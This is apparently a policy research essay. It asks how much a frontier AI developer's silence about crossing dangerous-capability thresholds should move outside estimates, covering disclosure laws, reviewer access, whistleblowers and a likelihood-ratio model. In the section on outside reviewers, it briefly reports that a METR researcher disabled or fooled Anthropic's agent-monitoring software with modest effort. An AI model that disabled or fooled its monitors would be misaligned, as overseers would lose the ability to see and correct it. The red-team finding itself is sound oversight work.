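New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million. Private individuals can't sue.

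New York comes closest to directly fining silence. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists a fine of $1,000 a day for not filing a required disclosure. A year of silence would cost $365,000, about a third of the maximum fine for a first false statement. A developer with bad news would therefore risk a smaller fine by filing nothing than by lying, although a missing filing is easier to detect.

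The EU AI Act relies more on informing officials. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) notes that developers have to provide details of their models under the Act's annexes and code of practice. The European Commission can fine a developer for withholding information it requests or for giving it misleading answers. The Next Web reports that since August 2026 these fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, which would be enough to stop concealment entirely in the earlier example. But the developer would disclose the information to the Commission, not to the public, so outsiders would benefit only if the Commission then took visible action, such as restricting the model.

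In an American share offering, investors can sue if the prospectus contains a materially false statement, or leaves out a fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. Silence alone is not always grounds to sue, and breaking a safety framework matters only if the prospectus misdescribes it. The penalty depends on investors' losses. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and they fell 4% when the truth came out, investors would lose $2 billion. Dye notes that investors in securities cases usually recover far less than they lost, but even a tenth of that loss would be $200 million.

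This liability may have prompted the declaration in Anthropic's prospectus. It works less well if investors welcome the crossing of a threshold, because they then lose nothing when they learn of it. It also covers only companies that sell shares to the public. Billings and colleagues note that shareholders also sue outside of share offerings, when companies stay silent before announcing bad earnings.

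| Rule | Does it punish silence? | Does it punish false statements? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only missing documents and incident reports | Yes, with a good-faith exception; also breaches of the firm's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Only missing reports | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for missing filings |
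| EU AI Act | Only silence towards officials | Yes, if made to officials | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| American share offerings | Only if the rules require the fact, or its absence misleads | Yes | Depends on investors' losses |

### What outside reviewers can see

Penalties work only if somebody is likely to discover what a firm has hidden. METR had unusually good access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, read their unedited reasoning and see private information about their abilities and uses. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort.

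The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact or anonymise their private information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

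Any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out. If a developer's name is missing from the report, readers can't tell whether METR never invited it, it refused to take part, or it withdrew after METR had seen something alarming.

Suppose a reviewer invites 100 developers, 20 of which have crossed a threshold. Fifteen of those 20 drop out, as do 20 of the other 80, for reasons such as cost or secrecy. If the reviewer publishes the list of invitations, outsiders can see which 35 developers dropped out, and 15 of those (43%) have crossed. If the list stays private, outsiders can't tell the dropouts from developers that were never invited. With 100 similar uninvited developers, 20 of which have crossed, outsiders see 135 that didn't take part, and 35 of those (26%) have crossed. Publishing the list would therefore make dropping out much more revealing, and so more damaging to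 the developer, without giving the reviewer any further access. Companies might refuse to take part if the list were public, which is presumably why METR allowed silent exits.

California requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. Readers can therefore tell when no outside evaluator took part, but not whether any had asked to.

Governments could see more than a nonprofit can, because they can compel disclosure. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes. Before release, though, developers often decide what to show officials. In Seoul, 16 companies agreed to give governments details too sensitive for the public "as appropriate", which allows them to withhold some. The commitment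 doesn't require anyone to tell the public when a company refuses. Government testing makes public silence more reassuring only if officials would visibly delay or restrict a model that worried them.

Employees may still know what their company redacts. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to investigate. The law's new protection doesn't cover telling the press, and the employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. New York's final law left out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

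A company will find it harder to conceal that it has crossed a threshold if more employees know. Suppose each employee who knew independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report would be about 10% with ten employees and about 87% with 200. Anthropic shows its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Colleagues influence one another, so the true figure could be much lower, but sharing such reports widely inside a company probably does more to deter concealment than a larger fine would in California.

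Rewards could raise the chance further. Marinovic and Varas mention the diabetes drug Avandia, whose maker, GlaxoSmithKline, agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion after four employees told the government about concealed studies. A federal law lets people who bring such cases collect 15–25% of the money recovered, whereas SB 53 offers protection but no reward. In another version of their model, an informant investigates only when the expected reward covers the cost. If an investigation costs $1 million and success pays $5 million, nobody investigates unless there is at least a one-in-five chance that the firm is hiding something. A larger fine with the same reward wouldn't lower that figure, because firms would hide less and informants would then investigate less.

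### When could an outsider read silence as good news?

Silence would be reassuring if developers had to state, on fixed dates, whether any model had crossed each threshold, including models they only use internally. They would need to be able to answer "we can't tell", or the rule would pressure developers who were unsure to deny a crossing. A reviewer with a right of access would check the answers and publish the name of any developer that refused to cooperate. The penalty for hiding a crossing would also have to rise with the developer's revenue, since a fixed fine soon becomes trivial for a fast-growing company.

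Parts of this arrangement exist in different places. Anthropic's risk reports come at fixed intervals and cover internal models, but the company sets the rules. California protects whistleblowers and requires documents from developers, but its fines are low. The European Union can impose large fines, but developers report mainly to officials. METR has had excellent access, but only with the companies' permission.

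When a large developer has released a model, these rules make a missing risk assessment suspicious and a specific denial somewhat more believable. The rules have much less effect for unreleased models. A developer can meet its legal duties by reporting privately, so its public silence about an unreleased model is still weak evidence that the model is below a threshold.

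## How far should a missing declaration move an estimate of capability?

When a firm hasn't declared that a model crossed a threshold, the model may be below it, the firm may have missed the crossing, or the firm may know and have kept quiet. An outsider who puts a rough probability on each of these can work out a likelihood ratio for silence. The calculation needs three numbers:

- $k$, the chance that a firm whose model has crossed the threshold knows it
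- $w$, the chance that a firm that knows is still withholding the news when the outsider looks
- $f$, the chance that a firm without conclusive evidence of a crossing declares one anyway, as a precaution

### The likelihood ratio of silence

A firm whose model has crossed can be silent because it knows and withholds, which has probability $kw$. It can also be silent because it doesn't know and hasn't declared as a precaution, which has probability $(1-k)(1-f)$. A firm whose model is below the threshold has no conclusive evidence of a crossing either, so it is silent with probability $1-f$. Dividing gives

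$$\frac{kw + (1-k)(1-f)}{1-f} = (1-k) + \frac{kw}{1-f}$$

A firm that hasn't noticed its model crossing the threshold behaves exactly like a firm whose model is still below it, so its silence carries no information. The ratio therefore can't fall below $1-k$, however honest the firm is.

Suppose 100 firms have models that have crossed the threshold and 100 have models that haven't. Of the 100 that have crossed, 60 know it ($k = 0.6$), and 18 of those say nothing ($w = 0.3$). Firms that haven't crossed, or don't know they have, still declare 10% of the time ($f = 0.1$), so 36 of the 40 that crossed unknowingly and 90 of the 100 below the threshold say nothing. Of the 144 silent firms, 54 (37.5%) have therefore crossed, but only 18 (12.5%) are concealing it.

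| Firm | $k$ | $w$ | $f$ | Likelihood ratio | From a prior of 50% | From a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 14% | 4% |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 37.5% | 13% |
| Opaque | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.94 | 48% | 19% |

Silence lowers the estimated probability of a crossing in all three cases, but only slightly in the opaque case. It raises that probability only if the ratio exceeds 1, which happens when $w$ is greater than $1-f$. This means that firms that know of a crossing have to be more likely to stay silent than firms that are unsure. If unsure firms declare as a precaution 40% of the time, firms that know would have to stay silent more than 60% of the time. If no firm declares as a precaution, silence can't raise the probability of a crossing.

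In the unravelling argument, silence is bad news. Silence is less suspicious here because it includes denials as well as cases where a developer says nothing. If the two are separated, saying nothing becomes somewhat more suspicious.

### Choosing the three numbers

The evidence on $k$ is thin. OpenAI found out about Astra fairly quickly, announcing its finding 25 days after saying that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. Anthropic concluded in November that it had met its AI research threshold, although METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have met it. METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which suggests that a firm can be confident without having looked hard enough. Managers of listed companies face no obstacle to disclosure about 65% of the time, but they have accountants who report the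 company's results to them. A range of 0.3 to 0.9 seems fair. The observed cases probably overstate $k$, because they exclude crossings that nobody noticed.

There are more numbers for $w$, but all come from listed companies. Bertomeu and colleagues put withholding by informed managers at 17%, and the lowest estimate by Ma and colleagues is 4.3%. Counting only managers with bad news, as before, roughly doubles these figures, to 34% and about 9%. The rough estimate from earnings warnings implies that 62% of managers who could have warned of very bad news didn't. For cyberattacks, the hidden share is 25% if outsiders discover every hidden attack and 77% if they discover one in ten. So $w$ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. No AI developer is known to have hidden a crossing, but outsiders wouldn't know about one that was hidden successfully.

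The last number, $f$, has the weakest evidence behind it. The main declarations since 2025 include four precautionary ones, and Anthropic has also issued three denials about its AI research threshold that admitted doubt, so $f$ would be four in seven. But this counts only firms that admitted their doubts, and a firm that kept its doubts private would normally not have made a declaration either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had triggered an early-warning alert or that they couldn't rule out a crossing. But an alert isn't a declaration, and Anthropic has since dropped its general duty to rule out a crossing. A range of 0 to 0.4, with a central value of 0.1, allows for these points.

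The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the other two at their middling values.

| Number varied | Range | Chance of a crossing at the low end | Chance at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$, the firm knows | 0.3 to 0.9 | 44% | 29% |
| $w$, it withholds | 0.1 to 0.7 | 32% | 46% |
| $f$, it declares when unsure | 0 to 0.4 | 37% | 41% |

How well a firm tests matters about as much as how honest it is. The chance that the model has the capability is 16% if all the most reassuring values hold, and 51% if all the least reassuring ones do. The second figure is slightly above the starting estimate because $w$ is then greater than $1-f$.

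Silence under a demanding rule looked very reassuring in the earlier comparison of Anthropic's policies. Here, more precaution makes silence slightly less reassuring because the formula assumes that unsure firms declare equally often whether their models are above or below the threshold. In practice, a firm just above the threshold will usually have more worrying test results than one well below it. If unsure firms declared 60% of the time when above the threshold and only 10% of the time when below it, silence from an otherwise middling firm would lower the chance that its model is above the threshold to 27% instead of 37.5%. A precautionary rule therefore helps outsiders only to the extent that a firm's doubts are stronger when its model is in fact above the threshold.

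The numbers should also differ between risks. For cyberattack, testers can see whether an attack worked and the ability attracts customers, so $k$ might be 0.8 and $w$ 0.2. With $f$ at 0.1, silence lowers a 50% estimate to 27%. For automated AI research, the baseline is unobservable and Anthropic has preferred denials to precautionary declarations, so I would guess $k = 0.4$, $w = 0.3$ and $f = 0.05$, which lowers the estimate to 42%. Novel biological weapons can't be fully tested and have no market. Setting $k = 0.5$, $w = 0.4$ and $f = 0.1$ for them also gives 42%. These values are guesses, but they would have to be quite different for silence about research or biology to be as reassuring as silence about cyberattack.

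### A denial compared with no statement

The likelihood ratio for a denial has the same form. If a firm that knows it has crossed the threshold denies it with probability $l$, and a firm without conclusive evidence denies having crossed it with probability $d$, the ratio is $(1-k) + kl/d$.

Suppose the middling firm's 30% chance of withholding consists of a 5% chance of a false denial and a 25% chance of saying nothing. Firms without conclusive evidence make a precautionary declaration 10% of the time. They issue a denial 60% of the time at first, and 80% of the time once denials become normal in the industry. The results below are for 100 firms on each side of the threshold.

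| What the firm does | Crossed and knows | Crossed without knowing | Below | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies, 60% norm | 3 | 24 | 60 | 31% |
| Makes no statement, 60% norm | 15 | 12 | 30 | 47% |
| Denies, 80% norm | 3 | 32 | 80 | 30% |
| Makes no statement, 80% norm | 15 | 4 | 10 | 66% |

Under the 60% norm, 24 of the 27 false denials come from firms that don't know they have crossed the threshold, so trust in a denial should depend more on the tests than on the firm's motives.

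A developer's denial that its model has reached a dangerous capability threshold is about equally informative whether or not most rivals publish denials. Silence is uninformative when few rivals publish denials, but it becomes a warning once most do, though only if the silent developer would normally have published one too.

Rivals' denials also affect the starting estimate. If several firms with models of similar strength credibly report that they are below a threshold, the silent firm's model is less likely to be over it. If that lowers the prior from 50% to 30%, silence under the 80% norm would put the chance that the model is over the threshold at 45%, not 66%. An outsider who treats the rivals' denials only as grounds for suspicion of the silent firm will therefore overestimate that chance.

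### From crossing to level

A threshold gives a yes or no, but an outsider usually wants to know how capable a firm's models are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses one such measure, the 50% time horizon, which it defines as the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so it indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the AI works on it.

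In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a firm's declaration comes $t$ months late, its models could by then handle tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{t/3.6}$$

For a delay of four months, this factor is about 2.2. If the best model could succeed at 20-hour tasks half the time when the firm should have made its declaration, the best model four months later could succeed at tasks of about 43 hours at the same rate. The factor is 1.2 for the 30 days that Anthropic's policy allows before it publishes a risk report, and 10 for a year.

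The doubling time is fairly solid for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizon would then grow by a factor of about 2.0 to 2.4 in four months. The horizons themselves were much less stable, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An outsider may therefore misjudge a model METR has tested by as much as they would by missing four months of unannounced progress.

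The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to about 131. Over four months, a doubling time of 131 days means growth by a factor of 1.9, and a doubling time of 165 days means growth by a factor of 1.7.

Doubling the task length also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of task length. Current models are well past that range, which helps the conversion, but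 nobody knows whether difficulty will level off again for tasks that take weeks.

A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI. For matching models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, practical ability grows less during four months of silence than a factor of 2.2 suggests.

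How much this matters depends on the threshold. Cyberattacks are similar to METR's tasks because an attack either works or doesn't. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas. Obtaining and using a biological weapon involves a lot of work that can't be checked automatically. Converting a delay into a factor therefore makes sense for cyberattacks, is doubtful for AI research, and is probably not worth attempting for biological weapons.

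The time horizon can also show how far silence should move an estimate of capability. Suppose an outsider's estimate for a firm's best model follows a bell curve centered on the threshold, with about a two-in-three chance that the model is within one doubling of it. Models above the threshold are then 0.8 doublings above it on average, and models below it are 0.8 doublings below. Silence from a middling firm lowers the chance that the model is above the threshold from 50% to 37.5%, so the average estimate becomes 0.375 × 0.8 − 0.625 × 0.8 = −0.2, or 0.2 doublings below the threshold.

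| Firm | How silence changes the estimated task length | Equivalent amount of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 33% shorter | 9 weeks |
| Middling | 13% shorter | 3 weeks |
| Opaque | 2% shorter | 3 days |

Silence from a middling firm should therefore lower an outsider's estimate by about three weeks of progress. If the firm says nothing more, its models will probably have made up the difference three weeks later. These figures would double if the outsider's initial estimate were twice as uncertain. They are based on the assumption that a firm is as likely to notice and declare a large crossing as a small one. Large crossings are easier to notice, which would make silence somewhat more reassuring about how capable the model is. But drug makers took longest to report their worst news, and AI developers may likewise take longest to declare large crossings.

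### Repeated silence

If a middling firm stays silent about ten models in a row, the ratio of 0.6 should be applied once for each model only if each silence is an independent test of the same claim. Applying it ten times would cut a 50% chance of a crossing to under 1%.

A firm's reasons for silence tend to persist, as Bertomeu and colleagues assume managers' reasons do. A firm that missed a dangerous ability in spring will probably miss it again in autumn if it uses the same tests, and a firm that withheld a result will probably keep withholding it.

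Repeated silence is also evidence of how candid a firm is. Suppose an outsider considers a firm equally likely to be candid, middling or opaque. For simplicity, the firm's models are either all above the threshold or all below it, and the firm has a fresh chance to notice and declare a crossing with each model.

| Silences in a row | Chance of a crossing if the outsider multiplies the ratio | Chance if the outsider also learns about the firm | Chance that the firm is opaque |
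|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 45% |
| 2 | 26% | 33% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 27% | 77% |

After ten silences the firm is probably opaque, and each further silence from an opaque firm adds very little evidence. Even 27% is too low for a real firm, because its blind spots and decisions carry over from one model to the next. Silences from several firms aren't independent either if the firms rely on similar tests, since those tests can miss the same capabilities.

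AI models also improve between silences, so a later silence concerns a different model. Say that silence from a middling firm has lowered the chance that its model has crossed the threshold from 50% to 37.5%. Six months later the firm has a stronger model, which has a 25% chance of having crossed the threshold if the earlier one hadn't. That raises the overall chance to 53%. A second silence lowers it only to 40%, even if the outsider treats it as completely new evidence. So the estimate can hold steady or rise through a long run of silences.

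### Evidence that should outweigh silence

Other evidence offsets a firm's silence if the likelihood ratio of that evidence is at least 1 divided by the ratio for silence. For a candid firm, the evidence must be at least 6.4 times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't. For a middling firm, 1.7 times is enough, and for an opaque one, almost any evidence of crossing is enough.

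A demonstration of the ability easily passes this test. If outsiders watch a model break into several well-defended systems without help, it makes little difference whether its developer has said anything about a threshold. The case is similar when a rival's model of about the same strength proves to have the ability, though comparing models leaves more room for error.

The judgement of a reviewer with inside access should also usually outweigh silence. Suppose a reviewer would call a crossing plausible in 60% of cases where one had happened and 20% of cases where none had. That judgement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and, combined with silence from a middling firm, raises a 50% estimate to 64%. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could disclose whether its findings depended heavily on information the company had redacted. That right is valuable because readers at least learned how much evidence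 was missing.

Tests of public models are less decisive for AI research capability, because the models that matter most may be used only internally. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The data points for internal models made that argument hard to defend.

A firm's own forecasts deserve more weight than the lack of a declaration. Anthropic wrote in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold. It still hadn't declared that it had crossed the threshold, but a firm well below it would have had little reason to tell investors this.

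The starting estimate can matter more than any of this. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Someone who treated Anthropic as a middling firm would have lowered a 5% estimate of the chance of a doubling to 3% after its silence, and a 50% estimate to 37.5%. Most of the difference between 3% and 37.5% comes from earlier beliefs about the pace of AI research, which Anthropic's silence could have done very little to settle.
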